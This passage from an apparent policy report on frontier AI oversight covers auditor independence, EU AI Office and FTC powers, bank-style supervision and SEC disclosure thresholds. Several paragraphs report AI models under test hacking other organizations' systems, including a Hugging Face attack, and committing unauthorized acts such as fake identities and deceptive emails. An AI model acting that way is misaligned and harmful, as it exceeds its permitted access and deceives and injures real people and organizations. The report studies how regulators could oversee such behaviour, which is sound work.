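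An early version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The weaker final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. Unless another rule prevented it, an auditor could therefore sign a favorable report and apply for a job at the company days later.

Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards. The Chamber warned that a registry without standards would lead to audits of uneven quality. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, answered that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

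The Chamber's warning has some merit. Gujarat also certified its auditors, but they still falsified readings while the plants chose and paid them. A registry helps the state find and punish bad auditors, but only after someone discovers the false reports. The California Senate Appropriations Committee estimated in *AB 1405* (2025) that running an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Repeat checks on a sample of audits would add to that cost.

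### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary AI safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. Each company also promises to create an internal team that checks whether the controls work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure managers fix the problems.

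Auditors under the accord check whether a developer's safeguards work, which is a better test than the one in Illinois's SB 315, where they mainly check whether the developer followed the rules and its own framework. The accord specifically covers models that hack or enter other systems unintentionally, as OpenAI's did in July. But it has no common test method or government-appointed auditor, and the companies will develop the standards together. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

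An independent board committee could reduce the auditor's conflict of interest by hiring the auditor itself, as audit committees do at listed companies. A chief executive who disliked a report would then have to persuade outside directors to replace the auditor. This would help less at a company whose chief executive controls the board.

### What does inspecting auditors achieve?

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of reporting companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards. They also want waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

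Audits can be seriously deficient even when a regulator regularly inspects the auditors. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. A serious deficiency means that the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. The inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

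Inspections nevertheless seem to make auditors more willing to report bad news. Some foreign governments long prevented the PCAOB from inspecting audit firms in their countries, and *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares those firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. The study is not a random experiment like Gujarat's, but it covers companies that still paid their own auditors.

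Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from its audit regulator, the PCAOB, and used confidential information from them and from someone still working there to learn which of its audits would be inspected. It revised some of its paperwork before the inspectors arrived, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI oversight body would recruit from the same small group of specialists as auditors and developers, so it would need strict rules on job changes from the start.

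A body that inspects AI auditors would also need standards to inspect them against. The PCAOB began by temporarily adopting the accounting profession's existing standards. An AI body would have to write most of its own, and until it did, its inspectors could check an auditor's evidence and independence more easily than the auditor's judgment about risk.

### Private verifiers or government examiners?

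Accreditation could start without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest several levels of certificate with endorsements for specialties, so an organization might qualify to test models for hacking but not to review a board's decisions. Under their plan, people in the evaluation field would set up the program. Established evaluators could then write rules that suit themselves, which is one reason to have a public body approve the standards.

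The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would have the federal government license and oversee private verifiers and would require large developers to hire one for an audit (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing gives the government more control than accreditation, but developers could still choose the most lenient licensed firm.

Government examiners avoid that problem. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares audits in nine high-risk settings, including aircraft safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm was great, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. The paper therefore recommends government involvement in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under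 public supervision could review governance and security, and run tests that only require prompting the model.

This division is sensible, although the study describes who does the work in each industry and does not measure who does it best. Government examiners are well suited to testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, because they may already have the security clearances and classified knowledge that a private auditor lacks. The study estimates that a large country might need hundreds of staff.

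The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private auditing industry.

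Its comments on a proposed framework also show how government testing could fail. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could proceed if CAISI missed a deadline. If the agency were understaffed, its evaluations would become a formality. Government examiners may also face political pressure, particularly when the president who appoints their superiors wants developers to move quickly.

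### How many organizations could do the work?

No official count of capable auditors exists. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 include six outside groups: METR, SecureBio, Faculty, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Redwood Research is a seventh. Most specialize in one kind of risk or test, and only METR is working at both companies under these programs.

Qualified auditors may be scarcer than auditing organizations. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI for a narrower task. If auditing a whole company took twice as many people, five developers would need about 60 specialists, not counting those who check their work. This is a rough estimate, but Illinois will need such specialists from 2028.

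Under Illinois's definition of competence, a large accounting firm could lead the audit and contract model specialists for the technical work, which is one way to increase the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest consortia. Accounting firms know how to collect evidence and document disagreements, but they also sell consulting and AI services to many of the companies they would audit. The EU code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. This is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, though a developer that offers poor access or low fees may attract few applicants.

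Advocates of audits may also have a stake in the rules on auditing. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from an audit requirement. The paper notes that its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

### Does an audit shield a developer from lawsuits?

The original SB 813 would have let private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" certify AI models. A certificate could have created a legal presumption in the developer's favor in lawsuits over harm from the model, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

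Critics of such schemes argue that a developer could pay a friendly certifier and then use the certificate as a defense when an injured family sues. The Gujarat results give this concern some empirical support. Certification would also move a decision about reasonable care from a court to a private body chosen by the developer. Supporters reply that developers need an incentive to accept voluntary scrutiny, and that specialists can update their standards faster than courts can develop the law.

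Under the compromise in California's final text, an audit done to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can tell the jury about a favorable audit, and the plaintiff can argue that the auditor was careless or examined the wrong thing. If the developer ignored the auditor's warning about the danger, the report could help the plaintiff instead.

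The family would first have to obtain the report, because SB 813 does not require anyone to publish it. A developer might hire the auditor through its lawyers and claim that the report is privileged. Capital One tried this with an outside firm's report on its 2019 data breach, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over. An audit law could prevent such disputes by stating that required audit reports are not privileged.

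The Institute for Security and Technology would keep developers liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection. Brundage and colleagues support narrower protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. Auditors have reason to want this protection. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified a French manufacturer's production of breast implants, which turned out to contain industrial silicone. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, even though the manufacturer had deceived its inspectors. The threat of such a judgment encourages careful work, but a small nonprofit could not survive one and might decline to audit a frontier developer.

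## What can regulators compel in confidence?

Regulators with investigative powers can demand information from an unwilling frontier developer, and they can often keep the answers confidential. An auditor, by contrast, usually gets access because the company has invited it.

### Which facts should stay with an authority?

Suppose testers discover that a certain sequence of requests gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Publishing the sequence would be dangerous, but an authority that received it could check whether other developers' models had the same weakness. A list of the weapon-making steps a model helps with most would also be risky to publish, but government weapons experts would need it to judge the danger. Thieves could use details of an unreleased model to decide what to steal, and competitors could use them to decide when to release their own models.

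At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the details they could not safely publish. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers what each side should receive before a training run begins. The table summarizes the results.

| Information | For the public | For the government |
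|---|---|---|
| Who will test the model, and with how much time and support | All of it | All of it |
| Security of the data center and staff | Whether it meets the company's commitments | The actual measures and level of protection |
| How the company will watch for surprises during training | An outline that reveals no weaknesses | The full plan |
| Location, owner and size of the computing cluster | Whatever does not make an attack more likely | All of it |
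| Training dates, computing power, data and expected abilities | Depends on the public benefit and the commercial harm | All of it |

The last row is the hardest, and Belfield does not say where the balance should lie. Delaying publication would solve part of the problem. The authority could receive the training dates and computing plans in advance, and the public could read them when the model came out, when they would be worth much less to competitors. Delay would help less with training data, because a competitor could still copy a good choice of sources.

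Receiving these facts together would also help the authority. More computing power, data and training time generally produce a more capable model, so Belfield suggests comparing them with the developer's forecast of the model's abilities. If a developer planned its largest training run yet but predicted no new dangerous abilities, officials would have reason to ask why. Belfield argues that this reporting would cost little, since developers already hold the information.

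### The powers that exist

The table lists the main compulsory powers over a frontier developer. The EU entries come from the European Commission's *Article 91* and *Article 92*, which reproduce the AI Act.

| Power | Legal basis | When officials can use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission request for information | AI Act, Article 91 | To check whether a model's developer complies, or when the act's scientific panel needs information | Must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline |
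| European Commission evaluation of a model | AI Act, Article 92 | When the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | The AI Office must first consult a board of member states |
| FTC special report | FTC Act, section 6(b) | To study a company or industry, without suspecting a violation | Generally excludes banks and nonprofits; the FTC may not publish trade secrets |
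| FTC civil investigative demand | FTC Act, section 20 | When a company may hold evidence about, for example, a deceptive practice | The company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it; enforcement needs a court |
| State attorney general's subpoena | State law, often on consumer protection | Usually to investigate a possible violation | Varies by state; a court can narrow it |
| Congressional subpoena | Congress's constitutional power to make laws | When a committee investigates a subject on which Congress could legislate | Enforcement is slow and political; the committee may publish what it gets |

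### How far can the EU look inside?

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can first request documents, then test the model itself, and finally require changes or restrict the model's availability.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines access for these tests broadly. Access can include source code, model weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. METR's access at Anthropic is much narrower.

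The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who lacks independence. METR and Apollo Research both have arrangements with leading developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experienced experts and independent ones.

In urgent cases, it can order a developer to keep a model off the EU market before formal proceedings begin, if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

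Articles 91 and 92 do not mention interviews or visits to company offices. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. The office could probably question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT, but it is less clear that it could question them about a research model with no product built on it.

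### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

One set of requests covered model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Ignoring a request, unlike skipping the talks, could lead to a fine.

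The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. According to Mondaq, companies have no duty to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but Article 91 requires them to answer requests about a model.

The European Commission's August requests for information came after a summer of hacking by models under test. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the two companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The Commission could therefore start asking questions early, and outsiders learned of the private briefings only because officials mentioned them. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

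*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating both companies over the hacks. Lawyers dispute how far the act reaches, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). If the act does not cover internal models, the Commission could not use its broad access to examine the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

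*Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this favors companies, which can claim secrecy with little evidence while regulators must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary". The criticism is partly misplaced, because the act uses "strictly necessary" to limit what authorities may request, and the Commission can require a company to identify the passages it considers secret. But officials may publish less than the law allows if they fear a lawsuit over a leaked secret.

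### What can American investigators demand?

Section 6(b) lets the FTC study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their AI investments and partnerships. A year later, its staff published a report on how cloud companies had gained influence over developers, leaving out confidential terms. In September 2025, the FTC sent similar orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, about how they tested chatbots that children use as companions.

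The FTC can use a civil investigative demand to investigate a possible violation. It sent one to OpenAI in 2023 with detailed questions about data security and false statements about real people. The public could read the questions only because The Washington Post obtained a copy.

On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Anthropic disclosed a compulsory FTC request in its prospectus, but OpenAI, as a private company, had no duty to tell the public whether it had received one.

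The FTC's legal mandate limits what such an inquiry can achieve. The agency can act against a developer that lies about its safeguards or unfairly injures consumers, but no FTC rule specifies how safe a frontier model must be. It would find it hard to act against a developer that had honestly described weak safeguards.

State attorneys general can use their subpoenas in much the same way. In 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sent civil investigative demands to Character.AI and Meta over claims that their chatbots misled children about mental health care. Unlike the attorneys general's special authority over OpenAI, these powers also apply to other developers, but they mainly produce evidence for a particular case rather than regular reports.

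Congressional committees can ask about almost anything on which they might legislate, including an internal model. But they are poorly suited to receive dangerous secrets, because they do not have to respect a company's claim of trade secrecy. In 2023, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Meta about its handling of online posts, and the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, later published internal company emails on social media. If a committee promised to keep a developer's test results private and then released them, the developer would have little recourse.

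### When the developer has to agree

Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. In May, OpenAI offered it access to cybersecurity tools, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to talks about access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*.

The American and British AI institutes still rely on voluntary access. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. Voluntary access can still be extensive. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key safeguards against hacking switched off. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the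 institute found 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including fake identities and deceptive emails. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them.

The institute published this finding, though it embarrassed both developers and showed that its own network controls were too weak. The risk in such arrangements is that a developer could offer less access next time and the institute could not require more.

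The US review framework of August 2026 is also voluntary. The companies that discussed it at the White House on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the text. According to Nolan's sources, a developer can submit a closed model for up to 30 days before release if it has state-of-the-art abilities and presents a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either term. It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download.

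The government asked for models as close to launch as possible, so reviewers would see little of the earlier development in which the Hugging Face attack began. The framework reportedly limits employees' use of a model during the review. Limiting internal use until someone had checked the model would be more useful, and that check might come months before the review.

### A compulsory system that disappeared

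The United States had started to build a compulsory reporting system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California later adopted. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results. The order also covered very large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense.

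In January 2024, the White House said it had begun using the law to compel these reports. In September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting. The department argued, in a passage Belfield quotes, that the government "needs information about the cybersecurity measures" developers use, because an enemy might disable a model the government relied on. Critics objected that Congress had written the law to help supply the military, not to supervise AI companies.

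President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule. He could end the reporting program on his own because it depended on an executive order. Congress could make a similar program harder to end by writing the reporting duty into a statute.

### Is bank supervision a good model?

Bank supervision is the fullest American example of regulators compelling companies to share information in confidence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. It normally examines each bank in full every 12 to 18 months. At the largest banks, resident examiners monitor the business year-round.

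Insured banks also file quarterly call reports, which are standard accounts of their loans, losses, deposits and capital. Regulators publish most of these figures even for privately owned banks, so the public can see more about the finances of a small family-owned bank than about OpenAI's. The examiners' ratings and criticisms stay confidential. They legally belong to the regulator, and the bank normally may not publish them.

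The reason for this secrecy also applies to AI. News of a bank's weakness can start a run on its deposits, and news of a weak safeguard can attract hackers. But a complete ban on disclosure would go too far, because a frontier developer might need to warn its customers about a fault an examiner found.

Bank examiners also have advantages that AI examiners would lack. A bank needs a charter to operate, so it rarely turns an examiner away. The examiner can compare the bank's capital with a legal minimum, but there is no agreed limit on the chance that a model will escape its test environment. An AI examiner could start with factual questions, such as whether the developer had reported every incident and tested every model it used.

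Staffing would be difficult. Stein and colleagues estimate that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Examining five developers for four threats, such as biological weapons and hacking, could take up to 240 people if each threat at each developer had a separate team. The AI Office added 38 people in summer 2026, AP reports, and they also have other duties. Sharing teams between developers would reduce the number needed, as would a reserve of approved outside experts, which Stein and colleagues suggest for surges in work.

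Most of these people would need technical skills. At the Food and Drug Administration, specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams, according to Stein and colleagues. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000 a year, while frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much. Congress lets the bank regulators set their own pay scales, and the OCC covers its costs with fees from banks. An AI regulator would probably need both its own pay scale and fees from developers.

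Examiners who spend years inside one company may also start to share its outlook. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors were too deferential to banks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed dismissed in 2012, had secretly recorded colleagues discussing how gently to treat Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied dismissing her for criticizing Goldman.

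Rotation can reduce this problem. Some American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, which allows a fair comparison of the two. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. An AI regulator could send a new team to each developer every few years, but there are so few specialists that some would soon return to a company they knew.

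### Who checks a regulator that works in secret?

Confidential supervision can fail without anyone outside noticing. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve knew about them but had not forced the bank to fix its problems in time. Depositors were unaware of the findings, although disclosing them might have started the bank run sooner.

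A company can challenge a harsh decision in court, but when a regulator ignores a confidential warning, outsiders cannot challenge that decision because they don't know about the warning. Banking law partly addresses this problem. After a bank failure that causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, the regulator's inspector general must review the supervision and issue a report within six months that the public can read. A similar rule for AI could apply whenever a model broke into another organization's systems. The inspector would read the confidential reports the authority already had and publish an account of what the authority did with them.

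The unpublished US framework would make even this kind of review difficult, because readers could not compare officials' conduct with the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, feared that officials would run an arbitrary licensing system in secret. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, as her FRONTIER Act proposes, so that people can see and question the agency's work.

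All three objections are about the rules rather than the models' secrets. The administration could publish the criteria for submitting a model, the list of officials who decide, and the number of models they review each year without giving attackers useful information.

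## Should a company's size oblige it to report publicly?

American law already requires some private companies to publish accounts even if they never sell shares to the public. The test in Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act depends mainly on how many shareholders a company has, so a developer worth more than a trillion dollars can stay below the limit.

### How the law counts shareholders

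In the 1930s, Congress required regular reports only from companies listed on an exchange. By the early 1960s, a large market had grown up outside the exchanges, as Cooley PubCo's *SEC Commissioners Speak* (2021) recounts. In 1964 Congress added section 12(g), which extended the requirement to companies with at least 500 holders of record and more than $1 million in assets. A holder of record is a person or entity listed as an owner in the company's share register.

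The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit. A company must now register if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration*. Accredited investors include institutions and wealthy individuals, such as anyone worth more than $1 million, excluding their home. A company over the limit at the end of its financial year has 120 days to register.

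Under eCFR's *Definition of securities "held of record"*, a corporation, partnership or trust counts as one holder, however many people have money in it. The company that issued the shares may also leave out employees who received them as pay.

Suppose a private developer has these shareholders:

| Investors | People | Holders of record |
|---|---|---|
| 30 venture funds with 100 investors each | 3,000 | 30 |
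| 20 special purpose vehicles with 250 investors each | 5,000 | 20 |
| Employees paid in shares | 3,000 | 0 |
| Individuals who bought shares directly | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 11,150 | 200 |

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company set up to pool money for a particular investment. The 8,000 people who invested through funds and SPVs count as 50 holders, and the developer has 200 holders in total, a tenth of the 2,000 that would trigger registration.

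Before 2012, this developer would have had to register because its employees would have brought the total to 3,200. The pooled investors would still have counted as 50. Restoring the old law would therefore cover companies that pay many people in shares, but it would do little about pooled vehicles.

If a company has reason to know that investors hold shares through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) primarily to get around section 12(g), it must count the people behind the vehicle. That purpose is hard to prove, because an SPV also spares the developer from dealing with hundreds of small investors. The issue attracted attention in 2011, when Goldman Sachs set up an SPV for clients who wanted to invest in Facebook. SEC staff later studied the rule and concluded that the agency had adequate tools to enforce it.

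The supermarket chain Publix reports to the SEC without a stock listing. It sells shares only to its employees and directors, and its board sets the price. The law required Google and Facebook only to report when they grew, though *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) describes them as having been forced to go public. A company that has to publish its accounts anyway has less reason to stay private, and Google's founders wrote in 2004 that the reporting deadline had hastened their decision to go public.

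### Count investors, or measure the company?

In October 2021, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, called for a new way of counting holders that would come closer to the number of actual investors. She pointed out that the number of private companies worth at least $1 billion had grown from 39 in 2013 to about 900, but she did not propose a test based on company size. The SEC put a new counting method on its agenda but never proposed one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also wants the definition of a holder to reflect a company's true owners.

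Strauss and colleagues, who work on the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, would count the people behind each special purpose vehicle (SPV) and more of a company's employees as shareholders. They would also limit fundraising under Regulation D, the SEC rules that companies use for most private placements. They suggest, for example, requiring a company to register once it has raised $1 billion in total or has 250 shareholders. OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in 2026, would meet the first threshold.

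dornamoini would keep the existing reports but add triggers such as valuation, capital raised, revenue and number of employees. The essay claims that this would not need a new statute. That is probably wrong, because section 12(g) is written around holders of record. The SEC can redefine who counts as a holder, but replacing holders with revenue would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

In September 2022, Senator Jack Reed proposed requiring private companies above a certain size to report publicly. The U.S. Senate's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022) would have required a company to register with the SEC if its valuation exceeded $700 million, excluding shares held by insiders and other affiliates, or if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least 5,000 employees, including contractors. The SEC could have adjusted the content of the reports for companies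 that met only the revenue and staff test. The bill had three Democratic sponsors and died after a committee hearing that December, according to LegiScan's *US SB4857* (2022).

The choice of trigger matters most for well-funded companies with little revenue, which probably include Safe Superintelligence.

| Trigger | Proposed by | Would it cover Safe Superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 holders, counting actual investors | Lee; Strauss and colleagues | Unknown, because the company does not publish its list of shareholders |
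| $1 billion raised privately, or 250 shareholders | Strauss and colleagues | Yes |
| Valuation above $700 million, excluding affiliates' shares | Reed's bill | Almost certainly |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least 5,000 employees | Reed's bill | Almost certainly not |

Reed's bill would have given companies 18 months to register, starting from the end of the financial year in which they first passed a threshold. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at about $5 billion in September 2024, a few months after its founding. If its financial year is the calendar year, the company would probably have had to register by mid-2026.

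None of these proposals sets a threshold based on the number of users, but the EU's Digital Services Act does. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society and pay for a yearly independent audit. A similar test would cover ChatGPT but would miss a developer that had not released a product.

Capital raised is probably the best measure of size for deciding which frontier AI developers must report publicly. A developer can train a powerful model with few employees, no customers and no revenue, but it needs a great deal of money. The amount raised is also easier to establish than a private company's valuation, which depends on the price a few investors paid in the latest round. The test would also need to count money from a parent company, or it would miss developers financed internally.

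### A filing for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues would also change what reporting companies have to disclose. They base the change on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, the report on major events. A company must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and may not unreasonably delay that decision. It must also describe in each annual report how it manages cyber risks and who oversees them.

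Supporters of the SEC's cyberattack disclosure rule believe it has made reports of attacks faster and easier to compare. But some companies used Item 1.05, which is meant for material attacks, before they knew whether an attack was material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report such cases under another item. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to repeal the requirement, arguing that early disclosure helps criminals put pressure on their victims.

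The proposed AI item would cover events that meaningfully affect a company's operations, customers, compliance or finances, such as a model mispricing loans. To help decide when a report might be due, companies would monitor figures like the rate at which users get past a model's safeguards. A new section of the annual report would cover how the company tests its AI systems, who is responsible for them and which suppliers it depends on.

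To find out what companies already report, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned commercial matters, such as partnerships, computing contracts and financial results, and few mentioned safety or risks. Companies most often used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events. The researchers take this as a sign that companies don't know where AI news belongs.

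The researchers also had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, classify the tone of the filings with enough text. It rated 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. The larger number of positive filings is weak evidence that companies are hiding problems, because companies must report material new contracts, which are good news. The study did not compare the filings with a list of known AI incidents, so it can't show how many material incidents went unreported.

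A larger limitation is that every company in the study already reports to the SEC, so the results are not direct evidence of what OpenAI withholds as a private company. They do suggest that becoming a reporting company would not by itself lead OpenAI to report AI risks in detail. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet together made only 56 of the filings in almost three years. Strauss and colleagues conclude that for such large companies, a compulsory section in the annual report would matter more.

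### Countries where large private companies publish accounts

In Britain, the EU and Australia, a large company has to publish audited accounts even if it has only one shareholder. It generally counts as large if it meets at least two of three tests.

| | Revenue | Total assets | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than £54 million | More than £27 million | More than 250 |
| EU | More than €50 million | More than €25 million | More than 250 |
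| Australia | At least A$50 million | At least A$25 million | At least 100 |

Smaller companies in Britain and the EU usually publish simpler accounts. The traditional justification for making limited companies publish accounts is that their owners don't have to pay the company's debts, so people who deal with the company should be able to judge whether it can pay them. This reasoning fits a developer's customers and suppliers better than a rule based on the number of shareholders does.

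The 2019 British accounts of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, showed a loss of £477 million on revenue of £266 million, all of it from other companies in the Alphabet group. They also showed that another Alphabet company had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Alphabet's American reports did not give separate figures for DeepMind, so the public learned more about the laboratory's finances from the accounts required by British company law than from the reports the SEC required of its listed parent.

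The accounts were nearly a year old when they appeared. That would be a long delay for a company like Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. These countries also don't require most unlisted companies to announce major events within days.

Mistral is almost certainly large enough that French law requires it to publish its accounts. An American developer's European subsidiary may also have to file accounts, but these normally cover only the subsidiary.

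### The case against a mandate

In *Unicorniphobia* (2023), law professor Alexander Platt challenges the claim that large private companies are especially dangerous to society. Listed companies have caused plenty of harm too, and Platt doubts that forcing private companies into the public system would make them behave better. It might make them behave worse, because public shareholders can press managers to raise profits at other people's expense.

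A survey of more than 400 financial executives supports part of this argument. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal reported in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005) that about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety testing is the same kind of expense, because a company can cut it this quarter and may not suffer for years. Safe Superintelligence said when it was founded that its business model would insulate safety work from "short-term commercial pressures".

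This pressure comes largely from the stock market, so it is a weaker argument against requiring unlisted companies to report. Publix, for example, has no daily share price. A private AI developer that reported would still feel some pressure, because investors who trade its shares privately would use the results to set a price. But private developers already face pressure from investors, whom they depend on for their next round of funding. OpenAI had to lower its target valuation in 2026 even though it had not published any accounts.

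Another objection is cost. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed American company about 4% of its market value, based on how companies kept themselves just below the size thresholds for stricter rules. The percentage should be far smaller for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because audit costs do not grow in proportion to a company's value. Companies' avoidance of thresholds also suggests that regulators should not set one that a smaller laboratory could stay below by delaying a funding round.

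The best evidence on how reporting duties affect innovation comes from Europe. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) uses the size thresholds in European law to compare companies with heavier and lighter reporting duties. It also studies Germany, where many private companies ignored the duty to publish accounts until enforcement tightened in 2007. Fewer companies innovated when they were forced to publish, apparently because competitors could learn from their accounts. Other companies benefited from the information, but not enough to make up for the lost innovation, and innovation became concentrated in a few large companies.

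These findings are a serious objection to low thresholds. Most of the companies affected were small or medium-sized, and accounts can reveal a lot about a company that sells only one product. OpenAI has many sources of revenue, and its competitors already know much about its business. The harm would probably be greater for a young laboratory, because competitors could use its accounts to see how much it was spending on computing and guess when it planned to train its next model. A law could let such companies publish less detail or publish later, much as European law does for small companies.

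### The SEC is moving the other way

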